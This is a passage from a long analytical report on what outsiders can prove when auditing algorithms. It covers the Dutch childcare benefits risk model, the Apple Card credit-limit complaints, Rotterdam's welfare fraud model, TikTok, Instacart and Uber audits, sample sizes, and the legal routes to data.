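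The evidence consisted of scorecards, training results, letters and statements by officials. No outsider ran the model on test cases, although journalists later did this with a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only summary counts, and Amnesty relied on the regulator's findings, parliamentary papers and the government's replies to its letters.

Documents were better evidence of whether the tax office used citizenship than a test would have been. A single line in a scorecard settled the question, whereas ProPublica, which did not have the COMPAS formula, could not establish whether race affected the scores. However, the scorecards cannot show what happened to the families the model selected, which anyone would need to know to measure the harm.

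### How much of the harm came from the model?

Amnesty calls the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal, and does not argue that all the harm came from discrimination. But part of its summary suggests a larger role, stating that selection immediately led the tax office to suspend payments. The regulator more cautiously says that selection could delay an advance and would often lead to a request for proof, after which the office paid any arrears if it approved the application.

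A delay could still hurt a family with a childcare bill to pay. Frans Weekers, then the state secretary in charge of the tax office, had warned parliament in 2013 that the extra checks might make honest applicants wait longer for their money. But a delay was much less serious than a demand to repay a whole year's benefits. The model could lead to such a demand only if a caseworker found something wrong and the tax office then applied the all-or-nothing rule.

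The number of checks also suggests that the model probably accounts for only a minority of the cases. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected at most 8,400 in the seven years from 2013 to 2019. The state has since compensated 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Even if every selection had ruined a different family, which is very unlikely, the model would account for fewer than one in five of them. Leaving out the 20,000 disputed cases in the headline raises the share to about a third. This is a rough estimate, because the monthly number may have changed and the rule about scores above 0.8 could have led to more checks.

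The all-or-nothing rule and the group investigations explain more of the scandal than the risk model does. The rule turned small errors into large debts no matter how officials found them, and it predates the model by years. The committee also traces the practice of stopping benefits for whole groups of parents to the early years of the scheme. CAF 11, the best-documented part of the scandal, did not depend on a risk score, because the tax office stopped parents' benefits based on the agency they used.

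Officials themselves also selected people by nationality. According to Amnesty, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. From July 2013, the tax office ran a monthly database search for the nationality of all applicants. When it suspected organised fraud, it looked for a shared nationality or family ties among the people involved as a possible sign of a scheme.

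Civil servants called some families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean are normally Dutch citizens, so the model's citizenship indicator would not have raised their scores. It also would not have raised the scores of people with both Dutch and, for example, Moroccan nationality, because the model counted them as Dutch. But the cabinet admitted in 2021 that the tax office had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign nationality or dual citizenship. For dual citizens, the cause must lie elsewhere, whether in manual searches, the choice of agencies or other indicators that happened to correlate with ethnic background.

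The model may have played a larger role than these numbers suggest. It learned from past decisions about which applications were incorrect. If officials had examined non-Dutch parents more closely, they would have found more mistakes among them, and the model would have learned to select more such parents for review. Police records could distort COMPAS in the same way. The model could also have given caseworkers a reason to distrust a family before they opened the file. Both effects are plausible, but the published documents do not show how large either was.

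Under fairer rules, however, the model might have reduced harm. The director of the benefits division said the model was meant to catch mistakes before the tax office paid an advance, so that parents would not face a large bill later. Until 2011, the office had checked applications only after paying, sometimes five years after. A family that corrects an error in its first month has much less to repay than one that learns of it years later. The discrimination would still have been unlawful under fairer rules, but a wrongly selected family would usually have lost only some time to paperwork.

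The model clearly discriminated, but it was probably a minor cause of the families' debts. The parliamentary committee mentions it only briefly and puts most of the blame on harsh legislation, group investigations and the courts. That fits the evidence, though the committee had not set out to compare the model with other causes. The regulator did not measure the model's effect on families either, because it was deciding whether the tax office had processed personal data lawfully.

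### Disputed compensation and withheld files

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. It had expected a few thousand victims. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the recovery operation is now approaching €12 billion. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is the state secretary in charge. She hopes to finish by the end of 2027 but still has thousands of objections to resolve.

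In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. It based this on interviews with seven people closely involved in the compensation operation and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 or more each, payments to those 20,000 people would total at least €600 million.

The dispute concerns parents who qualified because the tax office had apparently stopped their benefits without sending a letter, leaving them no chance to defend themselves. NL Times reports that the office's records showed many of these parents had received letters, and that government auditors confirmed earlier in 2026 that the records were accurate. According to the sources, successive state secretaries knew about the records but did not let staff use them because they feared seeming to treat citizens unfairly again.

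The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that counting the wrong payments would require reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because people widely assumed the letter records were incomplete. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not ask for the money back and that the wrongly approved claims delayed help for real victims.

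The figure of 20,000 means that the number of people compensated is a poor measure of how many the tax office harmed. It does not weaken the Ombudsman's findings about CAF 11 or the regulator's findings about nationality, because neither depended on compensation claims.

Many parents still cannot find out why officials suspected them. Dutch media reported in January 2026 that the tax office had for years deliberately withheld the documents behind its labeling of parents for intent or gross negligence. According to Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again*, Ymre Schuurmans, a professor of constitutional and administrative law, called this unlawful and knew of no other public body that withheld documents so systematically. The ministry responded that it had always been committed to meeting its legal obligations. Parents need these documents to challenge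 the label in court, and researchers would need them to work out how many labels began with a risk score.

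## Why did the Apple Card complaints not establish discrimination?

The couples who complained about the Apple Card had only two numbers to compare, the husband's credit limit and the wife's. They had nothing like the tax office's scorecards, which the regulator in the Dutch case eventually obtained. The difference between the two limits was enough to start an investigation, but it couldn't show how Goldman Sachs treated women in general.

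On 7 November 2019, the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses generally jointly own what they acquire during the marriage. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then tweeted that his own limit was 10 times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019). Within days, Goldman reviewed both couples' credit files and raised each wife's limit to match her husband's.

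The increases did not show that sex had caused the low limits, even though they looked like an admission of error. MacRumors (2019) reported Goldman's reply that it didn't know applicants' gender or marital status and had worked with a third party to check its process for unintended bias. In a statement published by 9to5Mac, the bank said many people got low limits because their existing cards were extra cards on a spouse's account, which left them with little credit history of their own.

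That explanation doesn't obviously fit the case that started the dispute. In *About the Apple Card* (2019), Jamie Heinemeier Hansson wrote that she had held credit in the US for far longer than her husband and had a higher credit score. She complained that the card's representatives had told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score".

### Why spouses are a poor comparison

In RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019), information scientist Osonde Osoba called the couple's experience "a rather tidy example of an algorithm audit". He noted that the couple shared all their assets, and reasoned that the algorithm should give the same credit limit to people with the same relevant inputs.

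But the bank considered more than assets. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that spouses who complained typically had different credit scores, and often different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a long record of varied debts repaid on time as a sign that someone will repay the next one, and sharing a bank account does not give both spouses that record.

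The card's design made such differences unusually visible. Many couples share one credit card account by naming one spouse as an authorised user, but the Apple Card didn't allow this. Spouses had to apply separately and got separate limits, which they could compare. The application also asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's. If one spouse entered the whole household's income and the other entered only a salary, the bank would have assessed them on different incomes.

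A reporter for Fortune (2019) had a limit of $20,000 while her husband's was $7,500, although their credit scores were nearly identical and neither carried any debt. Her case shows that a large gap between spouses can favour either sex, though it does not refute the other complaints.

People also choose whether to complain. Suppose that 100,000 couples apply and that one couple in 1,000 gets credit limits that differ twentyfold for reasons unrelated to sex. That makes 100 couples, and in about 50 of them the wife will have the lower limit. If those 50 tweet about sexism and the other 50 say nothing, the public will see only cases in which the wife has the lower limit.

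Outsiders recognised at the time that they needed better evidence. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told Mak (2019), in *It's This Invisible System of Harm*, that she would want statistics and a definition of fairness with respect to gender, but a handful of couples could provide neither.

### What the regulator found

New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, opened an inquiry within days of the first tweet. Her department interviewed applicants who had complained, met both companies and reviewed their records. It then ran a regression on applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers, made in the roughly 11 weeks between the card's launch and the first complaints. These applications predate the publicity, so Goldman's later credit limit increases are unlikely to have hidden a gap.

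The department found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that Goldman had judged them by a different standard. When the department asked about the people who had complained, the bank could explain every decision by factors such as credit score, income, existing debt and missed payments.

These explanations are weaker evidence than the regression. A bank can give lawful reasons for any one decision even if its model weighs those reasons in a way that puts women at a disadvantage. The explanations also may not cover the most famous case. Heinemeier Hansson said he and his wife lived in a community property state, which New York is not, so they were presumably not among the New York applicants, and the department published no specific explanation of her limit.

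Still, the department had little obvious reason to favour the bank. Lacewell had publicly dismissed Goldman's first defence, that an algorithm set the limits according to individual creditworthiness. The unit that ran the regression had also found improper practices at other lenders the year before. The finding is good evidence that Goldman did not give women much lower limits than men with the same credit records.

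### Equal treatment with unequal limits

Women could still have received lower limits on average. Imagine a lender that gives $10,000 to anyone with a long credit history and $2,000 to anyone with a short one, and that 100 men and 100 women apply:

| | Limit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | $10,000 | 70 | 40 |
| Short credit history | $2,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Average limit | | $7,600 | $5,200 |

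The average man's credit limit is $2,400 higher than the average woman's. But a man and a woman with the same credit history always get the same limit, so a regression that holds history fixed will show no effect of sex.

Whether this lender is fair depends on how well credit history predicts repayment. Suppose that 30 of the 60 women with short histories have spent years paying the household's bills through their husbands' accounts, and would repay as reliably as anyone with a long history. A lender that knew this would give $10,000 to 70 women instead of 40, raising the women's average to $7,600, the same as the men's. In that case, a flawed measure causes the whole gap, and the regression does not detect it because it compares those 30 women only with men who have equally short histories.

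If women missed fewer payments than men with the same credit record and limit, that would suggest the record underestimated women's creditworthiness, much as the health score underestimated Black patients' illness. Goldman would have had more than a year of payment records by March 2021, but the department reported no such comparison. Even that comparison would have left out everyone the bank had turned down.

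The department conceded that credit scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality" even when a lender obeys the law, because income, assets and credit history carry the effects of past discrimination. Before the 1970s, lenders typically required a woman to have a man co-sign. The department also warned couples that putting only one spouse on a mortgage limits the other's chance to build a credit record, and that lenders may give less weight to time spent as an authorised user. Crowdfund Insider (2021) reported that Lacewell called for stronger and more modern rules on credit scoring and lending discrimination.

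A better measure is hard to find. For a few months Goldman reconsidered some applicants with little or no credit history, using their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. It gave successful applicants credit limits of at most $2,500, but ended the programme after concluding that the extra data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### What outsiders cannot check

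ProPublica published its COMPAS data and calculations, which let Barenstein find a mistake three years later. Nobody outside the New York department can check the Apple Card regression this way. The public report describes the method only as regression analysis, "a standard technique". It does not disclose which outcomes the analysts tested (approvals, credit limits or interest rates), which factors they held fixed, or how large a gap remained between men and women.

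The result could depend on which factors the analysts held fixed. If they included Goldman's own risk score, for example, the comparison would have hidden any bias in that score. The size of the remaining gap matters too, because "similar" outcomes could differ by $10 or by several hundred dollars.

The department also did not disclose how it identified women in the data. *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2021) explains that US lenders rarely hold credit records and demographic details together, because the law against sex discrimination discourages them from collecting both. If Goldman really did not know applicants' gender, the analysts may have had to infer it, perhaps from first names. Misclassifying applicants would make any gap look smaller. In the invented example, if the analysts misclassified 10% of the men and 10% of the women, the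 measured gap would shrink from $2,400 to $1,920.

Blascak and Tranfaglia matched credit records, which don't include the borrower's sex, to US mortgage records, which do. In the November 2025 revision of their study, they estimate that men's total limits across all their cards were $1,312 higher than women's, about 4.5% of the men's average, after adjusting for factors including income, credit score and location. The gap came from people with very high limits. At the median, women's limits were slightly higher than men's. An average can therefore hide differences in opposite directions, and the New York department did not disclose whether it had looked for any.

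Their figures can't be used to check the Apple Card, because the data end in 2017 and cover only people who took out a mortgage without a co-borrower. A person's total credit limit also depends on how many cards they chose to apply for, so the researchers make no claim about what causes the gap. They think lenders are unlikely to be treating people unequally because software now makes most card decisions, but the health score shows that automation doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

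In a 2019 commentary, Osoba wrote that testing the algorithm separately for different groups would probably "have caught this bias", which assumed that the bias existed. The department later compared men and women and found no bias. But Osoba was right that leaving gender out of a model doesn't make it fair, and right to criticise the companies for giving customers no explanation.

### What the complaints changed

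The complaints led to changes even without proof of discrimination. Within days, Goldman dropped its rule that new cardholders had to wait six months before appealing their credit limit. An explanation of which information the bank uses also appeared on the Apple Card website. The explanation went beyond the legal minimum, since federal law required lenders to explain a refusal of credit but not a low limit.

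In June 2020 the companies also started a programme that gives some rejected applicants step-by-step advice on improving their credit. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had got a card. The department concluded that better customer service when the card launched might have prevented the dispute, and that pressure to meet deadlines had made the problems worse.

### The federal case of 2024

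In October 2024 the CFPB, the federal consumer bureau, penalised Apple and Goldman Sachs over the card's billing disputes and misleading marketing, not sex discrimination. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman, a presentation to the bank's board on 16 August 2019 had warned that the system for handling disputed charges was "not fully ready". The card launched four days later. Apple had the right to seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman caused.

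Goldman went on to mishandle hundreds of thousands of disputes. It failed to send about 145,000 letters on the outcome of billing disputes on time, or at all. In tens of thousands of cases, it held customers liable for charges they had reported as unauthorised without first investigating properly. Apple was at fault too, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against it. From June 2020, Apple asked some customers to fill in a second form about a disputed charge. Tens of thousands did not, and Apple never passed their disputes to Goldman.

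The CFPB also found that both companies had led customers to expect interest-free instalments automatically when they bought Apple devices with the card. Customers actually had to choose that option at checkout, and until at least July 2020 Apple's website showed it only in Apple's own browser. The CFPB cited tens of thousands of complaints as evidence that customers had misunderstood. These complaints could prove more than those in 2019 because customers knew what they thought they had signed up for, but not how the bank treated other people with the same credit record.

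Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. Goldman had to pay $45 million and at least $19.8 million in redress to customers, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*. Michigan Public's *Apple and Goldman Sachs ordered to pay $89 million* reports that both companies settled without admitting or denying the findings, and that Apple said it strongly disagreed with the description of its conduct.

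The public learned of the federal investigation in 2022 from Goldman's quarterly filing, according to FinTech Futures' *CFPB investigating Goldman Sachs over credit card practices*. It was unclear what had prompted the investigation. The CFPB's public database contained hundreds of complaints about Goldman since 2019, some about refunds and fraudulent charges, according to The Paypers' *Goldman Sachs' credit card unit investigated by US watchdog*. AppleInsider's *Apple Card's explosive growth blamed for Goldman Sachs troubles* also linked the investigation to customer complaints. Customers could report a missing refund, but they could not have known about the warning to Goldman's board, which the CFPB's investigation revealed.

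The CFPB released Apple from its order in September 2025, less than a year into a planned five years of monitoring. Goldman's order was still in force then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early* (2025).

In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, saying they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The 2019 tweets were also one-sided, but they led to an inquiry that examined both sides. ProPublica's reporters had used the accounts the CFPB published in several investigations (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*).

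## What can each kind of access prove?

Outsiders in the other cases had more access than the Apple Card couples, but what each lacked largely determined what they could prove. The last row of the table sorts their results by the four claims auditors can make, about difference, harm, cause and lawbreaking. The Apple Card column describes what the regulator had.

| | Health score | COMPAS | Gender Shades | Dutch childcare model | Apple Card |
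|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Age and criminal record, but no questionnaire answers | Yes, the researchers' own photographs | List of indicators | Yes |
| Outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Totals per group | Yes |
| Outcome data | Costs, diagnoses and test results | New arrests | Correct answers, known in advance | Totals per group | None reported |
| Group labels | Race | Race | Gender and skin type | In the totals | Sex, by an undisclosed method |
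| Model | No, but its objective | No | No | Scorecards | Not disclosed |
| Supplied by | A hospital | County and state offices | The researchers and the companies' customer interfaces | The tax office, on official demand | Goldman Sachs and Apple |
| Time in use before the finding | At least 6 years | At least 6 years | Unclear | 7 years | 11 weeks until the complaints, 19 months until the finding |
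| Claims supported | Difference, cause, probably harm | Difference | Difference | Difference, cause, lawbreaking | None |

Three of these algorithms ran for six years or more before outsiders published their findings. The Apple Card drew complaints within weeks because its outputs were easy to see, so the speed of those complaints is not evidence of a more serious problem.

Outsiders can generally use outputs and group labels to show that results differ between groups, outcome data to show errors, and the inputs and objective to show the cause. Evidence of intent and responsibility comes mostly from documents, such as the 2017 memo in which a Dutch tax office lawyer advised compensating parents.

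The five cases mostly fit this pattern. Outcome data reveal errors only in what the outcome measures. Obermeyer and colleagues point out, for example, that testing the health score against costs alone would have found no problem.

Control over inputs alone explains little about why a system produces its results. Buolamwini and Gebru chose every photograph and still couldn't isolate the cause of the errors, whereas the Dutch scorecards showed the role of citizenship without any test.

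### Rotterdam hands over its model

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained a working copy of a machine-learning model from the city of Rotterdam, which none of the outsiders in the five cases is known to have had. Rotterdam had used the model, which the consultancy Accenture helped to build, since 2017 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model used 315 inputs, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance, to give each of about 30,000 recipients a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents, while others had their homes searched.

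The journalists sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, and getting everything they needed took nearly two years. Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own performance evaluations, then agreed in autumn 2022 to hand over the model file. No other city among the dozens they contacted gave them this much.

Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists' access was unusually complete partly by accident, because the web file that displayed the charts also contained the actual records, without names or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the journalists decided to keep it for the analysis and delete it after publication.

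A simple comparison of men's and women's scores mixes the effect of sex with the effects of traits correlated with it, such as age or language skills. ProPublica had to use a regression to separate such effects. The Rotterdam journalists had the model itself, so they could run an experiment. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Only sex differed between the copies, so any change in a person's score had to come from sex.

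The journalists repeated this for the other inputs and counted a score as high-risk if it was in the top 10%. They had to change some inputs together to keep them consistent. For example, a person listed as having no children could not also be listed as having two. They found more than 130 such consistency rules in the code and data.

The experiment often gave different results from the plain comparison. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole dataset. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, that factor fell to 1.09, so much of the original gap came from other traits that parents tend to have. The plain comparison understated the effect of sex. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data but almost 0.02 higher when only sex changed.

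Language mattered more. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set everyone's Dutch to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

The journalists invented profiles of a migrant mother and a single Dutch man, and the mother was more than five times as likely to get a high-risk score. They had built the profiles partly from traits they already knew raised or lowered the score, so the gap is close to an extreme and does not describe typical migrants and typical Dutch people.

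The training data also showed that the model's harsh treatment of young people rested on very few examples, which no test of outputs could have revealed. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

### What the model could not show

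The journalists had full access to the model, but they never received the records of which people in the training data had broken the rules. Without those records, they couldn't calculate a false positive rate for women or for people with poor Dutch, or test whether those groups committed fraud more often. ProPublica, by contrast, had error rates but not the formula for the algorithm it studied.

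The training data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients. Scores were therefore higher in the training data than in the city as a whole, and the journalists had to estimate the real cutoff. The city retrained the model every year, so the results strictly apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

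Documents filled some of these gaps. According to the city's evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. If that means 50% more hits, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have broken a rule, compared with 21 of every 100 picked by chance. The code also included a test for unequal treatment by sex, age, district and relationship status, but the city confirmed it had not used the test. Experiments on the model would not have produced this evidence about responsibility.

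To learn how investigations affect families, the journalists interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through one. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own checks. It had suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists got their copy.

### Invented users

Outsiders who can get neither records nor a model can sometimes run a matched test, in which they invent two applicants who are alike in all but one trait and compare how a system treats them. If the same difference in treatment appears across many pairs, that trait must be the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues cite similar research, in which searches for distinctively Black-sounding names were more likely to trigger advertisements for arrest records.

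A matched test would have suited the Apple Card dispute because invented applicants can be given identical finances, which real spouses rarely have. But it would have been hard to run, because invented people have no credit history for a bank to look up. The method is easier to use on social media, where anyone can open an account.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested which political videos TikTok recommends. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, an automated program watched up to 400 pro-Democratic videos on some accounts and up to 400 pro-Republican videos on others. For the next six days, it watched whatever TikTok recommended. For comparison, a few accounts in Georgia skipped the first day's partisan videos.

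Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Differences in popularity, measured by likes, comments, shares and follower counts, did not account for the gap.

In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers controlled what each account watched, so they can be confident that viewing history changed the recommendations. They are less sure why the two sides fared differently. They explain that the Republican videos came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders, so TikTok may have responded partly to the style of video rather than party. They also cannot tell whether anyone at the company intended the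 result.

The researchers had no outcome data in the usual sense, because there is no correct feed to compare a real one with. An algorithm could accurately predict what Democratic and Republican viewers will watch and still give their accounts unequal recommendations. Whether that is a fault depends on what people think a recommendation algorithm should do.

Test accounts are also fragile. Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable. TikTok shut down some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection. The researchers had planned to collect data past the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but stronger bot detection stopped them after 11 November 2024. The study therefore covers only each account's first week, and only the months before the election and a few days after it.

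An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), mentions another limit. The researchers classified videos from their English transcripts, which were available for only 22.8% of the distinct videos TikTok recommended. In a large sample of videos without transcripts, the balance between the parties was not significantly different.

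### Prices and pay records from volunteers

Real users can also gather evidence together. In September 2025, researchers from three US organisations asked volunteers to put the same groceries from the same store into their Instacart baskets at the same time and send in screenshots. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. Basket totals varied by about 7%.

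The timing ruled out the explanation that prices had changed between one shopper and the next. Fourteen of the volunteers shopped from a single room in Washington, D.C., and got results like everyone else's, so location is also an unlikely cause. Instacart then confirmed that it ran price tests.

The evidence does not show that Instacart charged some kinds of people more. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender or income, which fits the company's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random. But only 193 of the 437 volunteers sent in complete and correct data, and they were not representative of the US population, so the test could have missed a small difference between groups.

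The report's best-known figure is its estimate that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. That is the gap between a family that always gets the highest basket price and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, most of the difference would even out over a year.

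On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the report came out, Instacart said it was ending the tests, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* explains that retailers and food brands can still test discounts on different customers.

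Screenshots show only what a company chooses to display. Data protection law in the UK and the European Union lets people request the data a company holds on them, and they can sometimes learn more by pooling these records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips from 258 UK Uber drivers who had obtained their records with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit. The records included what passengers had paid, which Uber's app no longer showed to drivers.

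Before Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023, it kept a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Afterwards its share varied from trip to trip. Uber said its average share had stayed the same, and the records support this, with a mean of still 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which pulled the mean down.

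Drivers' average hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers could also have changed. Drivers who ask for their records may be less happy with Uber than other drivers. But the sample is much better than a collection of complaints, because each driver's file covered good trips as well as bad ones.

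Uber also controlled what the files contained. In February 2022 the field that had recorded the passenger's fare began to contain something else, and it did not record the fare again for a year. The researchers therefore have no data on Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing. The files also had no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by the time of each transaction.

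A smaller US project, *FairFare* (2025), collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 before tips.

### How many people does an audit need?

An audit with the right kind of data can still fail because it covers too few people. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 5% of one group and 8% of another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's "power") and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the "significance level"). The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

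n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or roughly 1,050 people per group.

Only people who could have suffered the error count towards that number. If the 5% and 8% are false negative rates for a credit score, the auditor needs about 1,050 borrowers per group who missed a payment. If one borrower in five misses a payment, the auditor needs data on more than 5,000 borrowers per group.

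Detecting a large gap between groups takes far fewer people than detecting a small one. About 75 non-reoffenders per group would have been enough to detect the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates, and ProPublica had well over 1,000 per group. But among defendants COMPAS rated higher-risk, reoffending rates differed by only four percentage points between groups. Detecting that difference would have taken about 2,500 higher-risk defendants per group, and the data included only 854 who were White. Gender Shades covered about 270 darker-skinned women, which was enough to reveal error rates of 20% or 30% but not to distinguish 5% from 8%.

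A big dataset can also contain fewer independent cases than it appears to. Binns and colleagues had data on 1.5 million trips, but only 258 drivers from whom to judge how the typical driver fared. Similarly, the TikTok researchers' more than 280,000 recommendations came from 323 runs.

Zaccour and colleagues tested how limited data can mislead auditors. They trained models on public datasets, including one on about 25,800 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and simulated audits with different kinds of access. In one test, the model labelled Black people as future reoffenders seven percentage points more often than White people. More than 10% of audits with 1,000 people, and 25% of those with 500, showed White people as the disadvantaged group.

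Those figures may overstate the danger. By the usual formula, chance would reverse a seven-point gap in only about 1% of samples of 1,000 people. The simulations also retrained the model and resampled the data many times, which probably added to the errors. Zaccour and colleagues found that such reversals were very unlikely when a model was highly biased.

They also found that summary counts can work well, even when an operator adds random noise to each group's totals to protect individuals' privacy. Auditors will usually still reach the right conclusion if the data cover at least 5,000 people. Auditors who cannot query a model and have to rebuild it need much more data. In the parole example, they would have needed about 160% more than the full audit set to get reliable results. Querying the model without one important input could also mislead them. An operator that wants to protect privacy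 could therefore do better to release accurate totals than a small or incomplete set of individual records.

### The cases nobody caught

All these cases are known because outsiders managed to investigate them, so they cannot show how often outsiders miss a harmful algorithm. Calculating that false negative rate requires the total number of harmful algorithms, including those nobody has examined. If outsiders exposed five, those cases would look the same whether ten harmful algorithms were in use or a thousand.

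The known cases probably differ from the unknown ones. Large gaps are easier to detect than small ones, and Zaccour and colleagues cite other researchers' observation that proof of discrimination tends to emerge only once a problem is too extensive to ignore. Discovery also depends on luck, so a score as biased as the one Obermeyer and colleagues tested could still be in use at a hospital that turned researchers away.

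Selection can also make algorithms look worse than they are, because audits that find nothing wrong rarely become famous. The Apple Card case is an exception only because the accusation was already famous. We therefore can't use the share of well-known audits that found bias to estimate the share of algorithms that are biased.

To estimate how many harmful algorithms outsiders miss, someone would have to pick algorithms at random and audit each one. Rotterdam investigated some of its welfare recipients at random, which is how it knew that about 21% of all recipients had broken a rule. It could not have learned this from tips and targeted investigations, because they find a different mix of people. Picking algorithms at random requires a list of those in use, and in 2022 California's attorney general was still trying to assemble one for 30 hospitals.

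## What legal rights did the outsiders rely on, and what stood in their way?

The outsiders in the five cases used laws on public records, medical privacy, bank supervision, data protection and court procedure or, for Gender Shades, an ordinary customer account. None relied on a law about auditing algorithms. Each route gives access to some records and not others, so ProPublica had thousands of COMPAS scores but not the formula, while the Dutch regulator had the scorecards.

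### Public records

Florida's constitution gives every person the right to inspect or copy records that public bodies make or receive in their official business. Requesters don't have to live in Florida or explain why they want the records, so ProPublica, a newsroom based in New York, could use this right. Some states accept records requests only from their own citizens, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in *McBurney v. Young* (2013).

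ProPublica could get the COMPAS scores because the sheriff's office held them, but it could not get Northpointe's own files. Florida's public records law covers private companies that act on behalf of a public body, but not normally those that only sell services to one. The state also exempts trade secrets that a public body holds, so the county could probably have refused to release the formula even if it had a copy.

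Later researchers used the same source. Rudin and colleagues added probation data from the Broward clerk's office to ProPublica's files.

Private hospitals and banks generally have no duty to answer a public records request, so journalists could use these requests to investigate a sheriff's office or the city of Rotterdam, but not Goldman Sachs.

### Patient records

US medical privacy rules, known as HIPAA, normally require a patient's permission before a hospital shares identifiable records for research. An ethics board can waive this if the study poses minimal risk to privacy and the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the records. The health score study covered nearly 50,000 patients, so asking each of them for permission would have been very slow. Those who agreed might also have differed from those who refused.

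A waiver permits a hospital to share records but doesn't require it to, so a hospital that fears embarrassment or has promised its software supplier confidentiality can refuse. Researchers must also promise not to pass the records on except in limited circumstances, so others usually cannot check the results against the original data.

### A regulator's demand for data

The New York State Department of Financial Services had power over the Apple Card because its issuer, Goldman Sachs Bank USA, held a New York banking charter. The department regularly examines all state-chartered banks for fair lending, so it could demand Goldman's records without first showing a court that the complaints about the card had merit.

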